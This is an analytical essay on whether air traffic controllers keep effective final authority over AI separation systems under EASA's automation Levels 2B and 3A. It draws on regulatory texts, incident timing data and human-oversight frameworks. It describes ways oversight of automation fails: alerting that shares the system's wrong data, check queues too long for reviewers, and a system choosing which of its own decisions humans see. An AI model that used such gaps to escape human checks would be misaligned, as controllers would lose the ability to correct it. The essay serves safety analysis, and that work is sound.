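# Does the air traffic controller's final authority remain a real safeguard under EASA Level 2B and 3A automation?

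## What EASA's Levels 2B and 3A let the machine decide

An en-route air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart between the climb away from one airport and the approach to the next. The controller sits at a radar display in a control centre, often far from the traffic, and is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, either alone or with a second controller who plans how flights enter and leave it. Any two aircraft in the sector must stay apart by at least the separation minimum, which in en-route radar airspace is typically either 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft on their present paths will breach both limits at once.

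The controller resolves a conflict by instructing one of the pilots, by radio or data-link text message, to change heading, level or speed. The pilot confirms the instruction, and the controller watches the display to see that the aircraft complies. Many centres already have software that projects flight paths and flags conflicts, but a human chooses the solution and sends it. A pilot may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. The controller's final authority is the right to make the final decision on the ground about which instructions an aircraft receives.

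Artificial intelligence could take over much of this work, including sending the instruction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, sorts such systems into levels by how much they take over from the human. The controller's final authority comes into doubt at Levels 2B and 3A. At Level 2B, the system decides and acts while the controller supervises. At Level 3A, the system has full authority, and the controller steps in when alerted.

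### The table of levels

EASA set out the levels in its guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning systems, Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* (March 2024). The guidance covers all of aviation, so EASA refers to an "end user", who may be a pilot, a maintenance engineer or a controller.

| Level | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
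| 1B, human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

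The last column uses "authority" in a narrow sense. EASA defines it as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member" of the human-machine pair. By this definition, a system has some authority as soon as it may act without approval, even if a human can undo the action a moment later. The controller's authority can therefore fall from full to partial at 2B, although EASA also writes that the end user can override the system at any time at Level 2. On paper, the controller keeps the right to override at 2B but loses the right to approve actions beforehand.

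"Directed", "supervised" and "safeguarded" describe what the end user can still do. With a directed system (2A), the end user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. With a supervised system (2B), the end user actively monitors the system and can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and carries them out in what EASA calls "relative independence", while sharing a picture of the situation with the end user. With a safeguarded system (3A), the end user oversees the operation as a whole and can override selected decisions and actions, upon an alert, when safety or security requires it. After intervening, the end user may regain partial or even full authority, depending on the events and on the concept of operations, the document in which an applicant describes how people will work with the system.

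At Level 2B the controller may intervene in any action without a particular reason, whereas at 3A the controller can override only some decisions, and only on some occasions. EASA treats the full ability to intervene as a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2, so a system that doesn't allow it belongs at Level 3.

Levels 2A and 2B also differ in how human and machine share the work. At both levels, EASA treats the full set of tasks the system could receive as fixed. At 2A, a plan made beforehand settles who does which tasks at a given moment, while at 2B that division shifts in real time. In EASA's cockpit example, pilot and system share the goal of managing the flight profile. During the descent, the system handles speed while the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim. Each task belongs to only one of them at a time, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone.

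In a sector, that arrangement might give the machine the conflicts between aircraft in level flight and leave the controller those involving climbing or descending aircraft, with conflicts passing from one to the other as traffic builds up. A controller at 2B would then have to handle live traffic while also monitoring the machine's share, and the two tasks would compete for the controller's attention.

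An applicant classifies a system once, by the highest level its full capability reaches, and chooses the higher level if in doubt. The classification does not change during operation. EASA contrasts this with ordinary scales of automation, on which a system can move up and down as it operates, for instance after a partial failure. A system that resolves most conflicts by itself, but only offers suggestions when thunderstorms block half the sector, is therefore still a 2B system on stormy days.

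### One conflict at four levels

EASA's examples of Levels 2B and 3A come from outside the control centre. For 2B it describes a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, and for 3A an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The two air traffic management cases in Issue 02 concern predicting climb and descent rates and spacing aircraft on their way to a runway. Applying the definitions to en-route separation therefore takes some interpretation.

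Suppose that aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north, both at 35,000 feet and 450 knots, on tracks that cross. A is 60 nautical miles from the crossing point and B is 64. B will reach it about half a minute after A, and in a little over eight minutes the two will pass 2.8 nautical miles apart at the same level. That is a conflict. If B turns left by 5 degrees now, it will pass behind A with about 6.7 miles to spare. A descent by B to 34,000 feet would also work, provided that nobody else is there. If B turns *right* by the same 5 degrees, the two aircraft will pass about 1 mile apart. (The figures leave out wind and the time a turn takes.)

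EASA compares levels using a scheme from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues, which divides tasks into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Detecting a conflict involves gathering and analysing information, choosing a solution is deciding, and sending the instruction is acting.

| Level | Who detects the conflict | Who chooses the solution | Who sends the instruction | Who can stop it |
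|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | System and controller | Controller, with the system's options to hand | Controller | Controller, by not sending it |
| 2A | System and controller | Controller, or the system under the controller's direction | System | Controller, at any time |
| 2B | System, for the traffic it holds | System | System | Controller, at any time and for any action |
| 3A | System | System | System | Controller, upon an alert, where safety or security requires it |

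At Level 1B the system might list the left turn and the descent, and perhaps recommend one. If the controller does nothing, no instruction goes out and the two aircraft keep converging. A bad suggestion, such as the right turn, does no harm until the controller adopts it.

Level 2A allows two arrangements. In the simpler one, the controller picks the left turn and the system composes and transmits the message. In the second, the system also makes the choice, within a task the controller has set, and the controller can check each choice. EASA compares this to an automatic landing, in which the system decides at the last decision point to continue and the pilot can still abort the landing. The machine may already be acting in this arrangement before anyone has approved the particular action, so the border with 2B is less sharp than the word "full" in the table suggests. EASA distinguishes 2B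 by the system's ability to take over some authority on decisions, share situation awareness and renegotiate tasks as it goes.

At Level 2B the system decides on the turn and issues it, and the controller sees on the display that it is already under way. A distracted controller who would have left the conflict unresolved at Level 1B now leaves the system's solution in force, which helps if the system turned aircraft B left but is dangerous if it turned B right.

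At Level 3A the controller may never learn of the conflict between A and B if the system resolves it and no alert sounds. If an alert does sound, the controller has to find the pair on the display, work out what instructions the system has already sent the pilots and choose a better solution in what remains of the eight minutes.

The definitions do not mention that a controller cannot recall an instruction once the pilot has it. Unless the system holds each message for a few seconds before sending it, a controller who disagrees with the machine's instruction to turn right must send a second instruction to an aircraft that may already be turning. Overriding a decision in en-route work therefore usually means replacing it. A controller who only suspects that the machine is wrong has reason to look closer but does not yet have a replacement to send.

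### Guidance, proposals and law

None of these definitions is binding law yet. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives and a basis for later rules, and states that it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". It still has some practical force, because EASA can refer to it when handling a particular application. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), certification projects were already applying the first two concept papers (the second was then a draft of Issue 02) through special conditions, which are extra requirements written for a specific product. Existing EU law would also apply to a machine-learning system introduced in a control centre today, because an air traffic service provider must assess the safety of any change to its system of people, procedures and equipment, and the competent authority must approve the change.

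In Issue 02, EASA defined Level 3A but wrote objectives only for Levels 1 and 2, and only for models that stop learning before approval. It left reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, for a later issue.

Formal rulemaking began on 10 November 2025, when EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes its standards as covering systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, which means Levels 1 and 2. The proposal therefore covers Level 2B but not 3A. The regulatory affairs team of the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, describes the requirements as high-level and not tied to any one technology, and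 notes that they do not amend the existing rules for each sector.

A second proposal is meant to amend those rules. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as its date. EASA's terms of reference for the whole task include the regulations on air traffic management and controller licensing, so the second proposal is the one that would apply to air traffic control. The consultation on the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was announced as lasting three months but closed only on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's comment tool. On 10 September 2026, Ryan reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second, domain-specific proposal.

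Level 3 has advanced only in guidance. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from an explicit store of knowledge) and Level 3. EASA (2026) wrote in its announcement that Level 3 applications open the way to operations in which the human end user is "either remotely present, or not present". EASA's consultation page still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3" in early December 2026.

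The new text appears to leave the line between 2B and 3A where it was. The most detailed account of its wording is second-hand, from an unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which goes through the opening chapters. According to the post, EASA has added a Level 0 for background analysis that has no direct user and no link to a decision. Level 2 is now a "progressive release of partial authority" in which the human can override at any moment, and at 2B the human is still predominantly responsible. At 3A a person safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted. The post also reports two new ideas for Level 3, remote and delegated oversight, which bear on how to divide the work.

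In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described Level 3 more loosely, as automated operation with "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention". This phrase covers both 3A and 3B and omits the alert, which in Issue 02 is the condition for the controller's override. Someone who reads only this summary could miss that 3A assigns the controller a task at all.

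### The limit on critical software

One restriction in Issue 02 could keep machine learning out of the most serious separation work for some time, whatever its level of authority. Air traffic management software receives a software assurance level (SWAL) according to how critical it is, from SWAL 1, which requires the most evidence that the software is sound, to SWAL 4, which requires the least. EASA will at first accept supervised learning systems, which learn from labelled examples, only if their machine-learning components contain nothing at SWAL 1 or 2. For unsupervised learning, where the examples have no labels, it will accept only SWAL 4. EASA set these limits because experience is thin and nobody has yet settled how an applicant would show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It says it will revisit them as experience grows.

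The AI levels describe who decides, while the assurance levels describe how critical the software is. In principle, a 2B system could sit at SWAL 3 and a 1A display at SWAL 2. EASA sets no single assurance level for separation tools in the passage that imposes the limit. The safety assessment of each system determines its level. But a system that sends its own instructions can bring two aircraft together with a single wrong turn, as with B above, so it is a likely candidate for the upper levels. If the assessment puts its learned component at SWAL 1 or 2, EASA will not accept it for now under Issue 02.

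One way for a developer to stay under the limit is to let the learned component propose solutions and have conventional software, built to the stricter level, check each one for conflicts before it is issued. EASA rules out any reduction of the assurance level for items inside the machine-learning component. Another way is to rely on the controller. The provider's safety assessment covers people as well as equipment, so a provider could argue that a wrong instruction is less dangerous because a controller will catch it, and seek a lower level on that ground. The safety case would then depend partly on the controller's override. If controllers did not catch such errors in practice, the software would have entered service with less scrutiny than its actual effect warranted.

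Proposed Issue 03 may loosen the arrangement. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take the level below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case. One level is the difference between SWAL 2, where Issue 02 does not allow machine learning, and SWAL 3, where it allows supervised learning.

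Suppose the system turns B to the right. The controller may countermand the turn at once at Level 2B, or if an alert comes at Level 3A. At either level, the authority to override keeps B out of A's way only if someone sees the turn, recognises it as wrong and gets a better instruction to the pilot in time. EASA acknowledges in its September paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

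## Checking what the level label proves about the controller's authority

Two control centres could install the same 2B system and give their controllers very different jobs. In the first, a controller watches 12 aircraft, and the system shows each instruction for ten seconds before sending it. In the second, a controller watches 30 aircraft, resolves half the conflicts personally and sees the system's instructions only after the pilots receive them. Both controllers are allowed to intervene in every action, so both arrangements can fit EASA's description of Level 2B. The first controller has a fair chance of stopping a wrong turn, while the second may have almost none.

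A level specifies who may decide, but the way applicants assign levels does not establish whether that person is able to.

### What each definition takes for granted

EASA describes supervision at Level 2B as a capability of the end user, so on that wording a system too fast for its controller to supervise would not be a 2B system. But the applicant determines the level from the concept of operations and a functional analysis, before any controller has worked with the finished product. The level is then an input to the development process. The applicant therefore assumes that controllers will be able to supervise the system, and later trials may confirm or refute that assumption.

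At Level 2B, the controller can have partial authority and still have the right to intervene in every action, because "authority" in EASA's sense concerns only whether actions need approval beforehand. To be able to intervene in every action, the controller has to check each one after it happens, which is as much work as checking it before. If the system sends 60 instructions an hour and a proper check takes 20 seconds, checking fills 20 minutes of the hour. At 120 instructions it fills 40 minutes, and the controller still has other traffic to handle. The number of possible conflicts can also grow faster than the traffic, because each conflict involves a pair of aircraft, and 10 aircraft form 45 pairs while 20 form 190.

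The system stays at Level 2B whether traffic is light or heavy. EASA tells applicants to exclude from the classification any task performed by the human alone or by a system that doesn't use machine learning. That makes sense for classifying a product, but the excluded tasks are the ones that compete with monitoring for the controller's attention: radio calls, coordination with neighbouring sectors and conflicts that the machine has not taken on. The classification also leaves out operational tempo, the rate at which someone must make decisions to handle live traffic.

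The 2B definition also requires human and machine to maintain "shared situation awareness". EASA says in a note that an AI system has only a "situation representation", not situation awareness, and that it uses the shared term for ease of reading. Any situation awareness at 2B is therefore the controller's. A controller who has lost track of what the system is doing and why may have the same data on the display as the machine without there being any shared situation awareness.

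Level 3A depends on the alert, but the definition doesn't specify what triggers it. Suppose aircraft A and B are again on crossing tracks at the same level, and the system has recorded too low a speed for A. It then expects B to cross first, so turning B to the right appears to widen the gap. In fact A will cross first, and the turn brings the two together. If the alerting function uses the same wrong speed, it will predict a safe crossing and give no alert. Separate conflict-detection software that takes A's speed from radar could still alert the controller. Both designs could qualify as 3A, but the controller has a chance to override only in the second.

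It is also unclear what happens when a controller notices the right turn without any alert. On a strict reading of "limited, upon alerting", the controller has final authority at 3A only after an alert, and so has none at that moment, but a looser reading gives the controller that authority all the time and treats an alert as just the usual occasion for using it. To find out whether the system accepts an override without an alert, a safety manager would have to check the concept of operations and then test the equipment.

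The rule that an applicant in doubt assumes the higher level is cautious if a higher level brings more scrutiny. But at the border between 2B and 3A, following it moves the applicant from a level with objectives in Issue 02 to one without any. That gives applicants a reason to resolve their doubts in favour of 2B, for which they must show that the end user can intervene in every decision or action. It is much easier to demonstrate that an override button works than that a controller with 30 aircraft will press it in time.

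### From "overridable" to "safeguarded"

The wording of Level 3A has changed since EASA published Issue 01 of the concept paper in December 2021. Issue 01 did not subdivide Level 2, and its table of levels had no column for the end user's authority.

| | Issue 01 (2021) | Issue 02 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of Level 3A | More autonomous AI | Safeguarded advanced automation |
| Term for its decisions and actions | Overridable | Safeguarded |
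| When the human can override | When safety and security require it, *for example* upon an alert | When safety and security require it, upon an alert |
| Human's authority | Not stated | Limited, upon alerting |
| What separates 3A from 3B | Whether a human can override the system | Whether an end user is in the loop |

EASA had already limited the override to cases of safety and security in 2021, and the definition of "safeguarded" still includes it, so the new name did not abolish a general right to override. Dropping "for example" matters more, because it made the alert part of the definition in 2024. In the 2021 wording, an alert was one possible reason for the controller to step in, and the controller's own suspicion could have been another.

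The last row of the table shows a change in the boundary between Levels 3A and 3B. Under the 2021 test, a system that nobody could override belonged at 3B, even if someone was sitting in front of it. In Issue 02, EASA draws the line, "for the time being", solely by whether an end user is present in the loop of operations. A person can be present without being able to do anything useful. Under the definition of 3A, the end user must still be able to override selected decisions, so presence alone should not be enough, but that ability is no longer part of the boundary test.

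Level 2 also changed. The 2021 version described everything at that level as "overseen and overridable", with the human closely monitoring every decision and action. The 2024 version keeps the cross-check of every decision in its definition of 2A, but for 2B it guarantees intervention in *actions*.

### The wider objection to levels

Researchers criticised such scales well before EASA drew up its own. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) rejected the idea that autonomy can be measured on a single scale. They separated self-sufficiency, a machine's capacity to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A system can have either without the other, for example when it is free to act in traffic it handles badly. EASA's levels mainly measure self-directedness. The same distinction applies to the controller,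 who may be free to override the system but lack the means to do so.

Bradshaw and colleagues also listed as myths the ideas that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning future systems and that a machine can replace a human in one function without changing the rest of the work. A controller who resolves conflicts learns from doing so, for example, which aircraft are climbing slowly and which pilots are late to respond. If the system resolves the conflicts, the controller loses this source of knowledge but still needs the knowledge to judge whether the system is wrong.

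*Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), a guide by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) for its member associations, advises against using automation levels and taxonomies at all and prefers the word "technology" to "automation". IFATCA argues that scales of automation present human and machine as separate and the elimination of the human operator as the goal. Full automation would require designers to predict every situation that can arise, which IFATCA considers impossible in aviation. It wants designers to treat people, organisations and machines as one joint system and to judge the performance of the whole.

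IFATCA, drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, also criticises the "left-over" strategy, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they do not know how to automate. The operator then has to step in when the technology cannot handle a situation, usually a complex and urgent one. IFATCA expects this to lead eventually to a loss of control, because an operator made passive by the design can no longer contribute meaningfully to the recovery. If that is right, the controller's power to override at Level 3A is weakest in the situations it is reserved for.

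The federation has since applied this view to AI tools in IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026). The group asks that controllers stay active in the core control loops, with automation supplying recommendations and explanations, and that any AI output reach the controller as information. In EASA's terms, this is essentially Level 1. A 2B system would be the wrong design by this standard even if its override worked well. Besides technical performance, the group wants developers to validate tools on handovers and coordination, including in abnormal and degraded conditions.

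IFATCA represents the people whose jobs are at stake. Its guidance draws on research on human-machine systems and on controllers' experience, but reports no trial in which controllers working without levels did better. Abolishing levels also doesn't help a regulator decide which of two systems needs closer scrutiny. A scale that ends in full automation doesn't oblige anyone to go that far, although IFATCA's objection is stronger when planners set dates for the steps.

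### The human's role in SESAR's roadmap

In its *Automation roadmap*, the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that coordinates research on modernising air traffic management, expects European air traffic management to be at automation level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, level 4 by 2045. SESAR uses its own scale, which differs from EASA's, and assigns the human a role at each of four levels.

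| SESAR level | Human role | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Makes all decisions, using an overview of the feasible options |
| 2 | Director | Evaluates the solution that the automation considers optimal, improves it where necessary and has the final say |
| 3 | Supervisor | Decides which aircraft or tasks the automation handles, oversees it and can override it |
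| 4 | Safeguarder | Supervises a system that operates fully autonomously and may suggest a return to a lower level |

Going by these descriptions, the supervisor is close to EASA's Level 2B and the safeguarder to 3A. Readers can easily confuse the two scales, because level 3 means supervision in SESAR's and advanced automation in EASA's.

SESAR Joint Undertaking gives only the director the "final say". The supervisor can instead override the automation when an "operational understanding" that the automation lacks makes its decision inappropriate. A controller might know, for example, that a military area is about to become active. This is a sensible reason for having a supervisor, but it assumes that the supervisor has information about the traffic that the machine lacks. Under the same roadmap, controllers would cover wider areas, and their competence would be tied to operating the system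 efficiently rather than to specific sectors. They would then have less of the local knowledge the override depends on.

The roadmap describes one trigger for the safeguarder. When the system detects that it risks leaving the conditions it was designed for, it suggests moving back to level 3 or lower. This covers a thunderstorm outside the system's design limits, but not the wrong speed for aircraft A if the system classifies the situation as an ordinary crossing well within those limits.

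Two differences favour SESAR. Its levels can change during operation, so they follow the controller's actual role more closely than EASA's static label does. The supervisor also chooses which aircraft to hand over, and can keep the traffic that looks difficult. SESAR promises to involve controllers early in the design and to match its expectations of them to human capabilities. But it also wants humans to concentrate on tasks and situations "too complex for automation to handle", which fairly describes the strategy that IFATCA attacks.

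### EASA's reply

Much of this criticism judges the label by a purpose EASA never gave it. According to EASA, the classification is meant "merely to provide a generic and consistent reference" for all aviation domains. The level and the system's criticality together determine which objectives an applicant must meet, but the level does not show whether the controller's final authority is an effective safeguard.

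The evidence about the human is supposed to come from those objectives. Issue 02's human factors chapter covers explanations for the end user, human-AI teaming, interaction style, error management and failure management. Under EASA's definition of explainability, information has to reach the human in an appropriate form and at an appropriate time. The concept of operations should describe scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected, as well as normal ones. EASA also anticipates that applicants will involve end-user representatives from planning through to approval. A controller in the second centre above could use these provisions to challenge the design without disputing its label.

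In its September paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA said that a human "in the loop" is not enough and asked for a "clear and workable human role", covering training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It acknowledged that operators may trust a system too much or too little. The paper's passage on AI tools that approved organisations use in their work provides a useful standard of comparison. Such a tool may be exempt from qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone verifies its outputs fully and independently. Otherwise, if people rely on the outputs, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. A controller does not meet that standard of verification by glancing at some of a 2B system's instructions, which is incomplete, or by checking them against the system's own predictions, which is not independent.

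The reply is convincing about the Level 2B label, because a classification doesn't need to measure performance if another part of the guidance does. "Level 2B" should therefore not count as evidence in a safety case that the controller will catch errors. Reviewers should ask instead for the results obtained under the human factors objectives.

Issue 02 has no objectives for Level 3A, and EASA describes Proposed Issue 03, which is still a draft, as a "vector of exploration". An applicant with a 3A system for separating aircraft can therefore cite a definition that gives the controller an override, but no settled guidance on how to show that the override works.

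### What an effective override requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a person who oversees an AI system: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An EASA level grants permission to use causal power, but the other three conditions depend on the display, the training, the roster and the employer. A tired controller may lack self-control in this sense. A controller whose managers reward throughput may have the wrong intentions and accept doubtful instructions to keep traffic moving.

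Philosophers who write about "meaningful human control" use a different test. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions. The first, called tracking, is that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts of its environment. The second is that its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or operates it and who understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it. A controller who presses a button without understanding the situation does not satisfy the second condition.

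Their account is also a reason not to put too much weight on the override. The person with the necessary understanding may be a designer, and a system can track human reasons without anyone intervening in real time. A 3A system could therefore be under meaningful human control even if its controller could never stop a wrong turn. That would be a reason to trust the system, but it would not support a safety case that counts the controller as a separate barrier against the system's errors. Anyone assessing the override has to examine that barrier.

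*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns such conditions into a framework that an inspector could use. The framework, which came out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and other fields, divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring has three preconditions: the relevant information is available in time, the overseer detects it, and the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention has two: the overseer is capable of acting (which includes having the authority, skill and willingness to do so), and the action is feasible in the circumstances. EASA's label concerns authority, which is only part of one of these five preconditions.

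Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, the human takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the human finds a faulty output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the human corrects the system's errors and leaves its good decisions alone, so the two together may do better than either alone. Level 3A relies mostly on handover, and 2B mostly on error detection. Synergy includes leaving good decisions alone because overriding has its own risks. For example, a controller who cancels a correct left turn for aircraft B brings back the conflict the system had solved.

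In an appendix that applies the framework to air traffic control, Gaube and colleagues write that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in this field. The controllers they describe work with predictions, conflict alerts and recommended solutions, and can accept, modify or reject each recommendation. That is close to Level 1B, where nothing goes out until the controller sends it, so the claim does not carry over to 2B or 3A. The appendix is also a worked example by co-authors with knowledge of the field, and it reports no measurements from a control room. Even in that setting, it lists heavy workload and an unclear division of responsibility between controllers and their supervisors as ways oversight can fail.

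For an en-route controller, these conditions amount to four checks. Time gets its own check because a controller cannot pause the aircraft to think. The table applies the checks to the case in which the system turns B to the right.

| Check | What has to be true | In the case of aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough time remains to find the error and restore a safe distance | The aircraft will meet in about eight minutes, and B needs part of that to turn again |
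| Noticing | The controller sees the decision or its effect | One track among many has changed by 5 degrees |
| Judging | The controller recognises a wrong decision as wrong, and a right one as right | B should pass behind A, and is now heading for a point about 1 mile from it |
| Taking over | The controller has a better solution and can get it to the pilot | B needs a left turn, which must be larger the longer the error lasts, or a descent if the level below is free |

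Timely information, the first precondition in Gaube and colleagues, affects both the time a controller has and what the controller notices. Correct interpretation is part of judging. So are self-control and fitting intentions, which Sterz and colleagues describe, because fatigue and pressure to keep traffic moving affect what a controller is prepared to question. Capability and feasibility are part of taking over, although feasibility also depends on the time left.

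An override has to pass all four checks: the error must leave enough time, and the controller must notice it, judge it correctly and put it right. The override's chance of success is the four pass rates multiplied together, with each rate counted only among the errors that passed the previous check. If each rate is 90 per cent, the override works in about 66 per cent of cases. If only half of the errors leave enough time, it works in at most half of cases, however alert and skilled the controller is.

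## Working out how much time the controller has to override

An override works only if the aircraft can move far enough before it breaches the separation minimum with another, so the controller has to act well before that point. To work out how long before, a safety manager can draw up a time budget by listing the steps from a wrong machine decision to a safe distance, estimating how long each takes, and comparing the total with the time left until the aircraft breach the minimum.

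The controller has to detect the problem, understand it, choose a better instruction and transmit it. The pilot reads the instruction back so that the controller can catch a mishearing, then carries it out. The aircraft then needs time to climb, descend or turn.

### Durations from real incidents

Some of these durations come from a project for EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that supports air traffic management across Europe. *PASS Final report* (Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) analysed 180 incidents in which at least one warning system had gone off on the ground or in a cockpit. Many of the incidents were from France, Switzerland and Germany in 2007 and 2008. The ground system, short-term conflict alert, projects the aircraft's tracks a short way ahead and warns the controller of a possible loss of separation. On average, controllers gave their first instruction about 10 seconds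 after this alert, and aircraft began to manoeuvre about 10 seconds later.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, covers a mid-air collision in 2002. An urgent instruction to descend took just under 8 seconds to transmit. The report assumes a normal descent rate of about 1,000 feet a minute, so an aircraft needs about a minute to gain the minimum vertical separation.

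| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detect, understand, choose | 10 s | Average from alert to first instruction (Aveneau and colleagues) |
| Transmit | 8 s | One urgent instruction (BFU) |
| Read back | 0 s | Assumes that the pilot acts while reading back |
| Pilot response | 10 s | Average from instruction to manoeuvre (Aveneau and colleagues) |
| Aircraft response | 60 s | 1,000 feet at a normal rate of descent (BFU) |
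| Total | 88 s | |

The total may be a few seconds too high, because the pilot's 10 seconds may already include part of the transmission. In other respects it is optimistic. The controllers in these incidents had an alert to point them to the conflict, and they did not first have to work out what a machine had told the pilots and why. A few acted before the alert came, and controllers did not react to about one alert in seven. An average also doesn't show how long the slow cases took, and the sample leans towards serious incidents, so the figures may not hold for ordinary traffic.

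The estimate of zero seconds for the readback is also unreliable. When the crew in the 2002 accident did not acknowledge the instruction, the controller repeated it 14 seconds after starting the first message.

### Two aircraft head-on

Suppose two aircraft at the same level fly straight towards each other at 480 knots each. They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 37 miles apart, they take two minutes to close the 32 miles to the 5-mile separation minimum. They would collide 19 seconds later.

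With 88 seconds of the two minutes already committed, the controller has 32 seconds to spare. Any delay in looking at the display or deciding that the machine is wrong comes out of those 32 seconds. The table shows how the set of available solutions shrinks the later the aircraft starts to respond. It assumes that only one aircraft manoeuvres, that it banks at 25 degrees in a turn, and that there is no wind.

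| Aircraft starts to respond after | Descent at 1,000 feet a minute | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| 28 s | Reaches 1,000 feet with 32 s to spare | About 22 degrees preserves 5 miles |
| 60 s | Reaches 1,000 feet just in time | About 35 degrees preserves 5 miles |
| 88 s | Has gained about 530 feet when the aircraft are 5 miles apart | Even a continuous turn leaves only about 3 miles |

In the last row, the controller would have to move both aircraft or order a steeper descent. Instructing both aircraft takes longer. In the incidents Aveneau and colleagues studied, controllers often did this, with about 10 seconds between the two messages.

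The controller has much more time when crossing traffic is spotted early. When the machine turned aircraft B the wrong way in the earlier example, a little over eight minutes remained. After subtracting the 88 seconds, the controller has about six minutes to notice and judge the error. The time available for an override therefore depends heavily on when the system acts. A designer may want it to wait, because predictions improve as the aircraft get closer and some apparent conflicts disappear by themselves. But waiting reduces the controller's time to correct the system by the same amount.

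### Reviewing 180 decisions an hour

The time budget so far assumes that the controller starts on the problem at once. But at Level 2B, the wrong decision arrives among many right ones. If 60 flights an hour pass through the sector and the machine makes three decisions about each, the controller has 180 decisions to review. That allows 20 seconds per decision if the controller does nothing else, or 10 seconds if the controller's own traffic takes up half the hour.

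Decisions also arrive in bunches, so some have to wait for the controller's attention. If they arrive at random and every check takes the same time *s*, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins as *ρs* / (2(1 − *ρ*)), where *ρ* is the fraction of the hour spent checking.

| Time per check | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait before a check starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 50% | 5 s |
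| 15 s | 75% | 23 s |
| 18 s | 90% | 81 s |
| 20 s | 100% | Grows without limit |

At 18 seconds per check, the controller can in theory check every decision in the hour. But the average wait is 81 seconds, far more than the 32 seconds to spare in the head-on case. A controller who took urgent decisions first would reach them sooner than the formula predicts, provided the controller could recognise which ones were urgent.

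Above some rate of decisions, controllers at Level 2B can check only a sample of them, even though they are still allowed to intervene in every action. An applicant could state the highest rate at which controllers can check every decision, using check times measured on the actual display and allowing for the controllers' other work.

The system could also rank its decisions by how doubtful they are and show the controller only the most doubtful ones. This would reduce the controller's workload, but the system would then determine which decisions get checked. If it rated a wrong turn as safe because of a false speed, as in the earlier example, that turn would go to the bottom of the list and the controller would not see it.

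### How early a Level 3A alert must come

On the figures above, a Level 3A alert would have to come at least 88 seconds before the aircraft breach the separation minimum, when aircraft flying head-on are still about 28 miles apart. That is enough time only for a controller who responds at average speed and already knows the traffic. If a controller who has not been following the traffic needs another minute to understand it, the alert has to come about two and a half minutes before the breach, at 44 miles. The extra minute is an assumption that a provider would have to replace with a measurement.

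Existing conflict alerts often come much later. In the incidents that Aveneau and colleagues examined, the average warning in en-route airspace came 26 seconds before the loss of separation, though the times varied widely. If the controller and pilot take 10 seconds each, the aircraft has 6 seconds left, enough to descend about 100 feet. In a head-on encounter, it has a further 19 seconds before the collision and could descend about 400 feet in all. An alert this late can help prevent a collision, but an ordinary descent can't then preserve the separation minimum.

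Providers use such an alert as a safety net in case normal separation fails. The EUROCONTROL principles that Aveneau and colleagues cite rule out relying on it to assure separation, and providers disregard it when they calculate how much traffic a sector can take. If a Level 3A design makes the alert the controller's only cue to take over, the alert becomes part of the normal means of keeping aircraft apart, and the provider can't rely on the safety case made for its use as a safety net.

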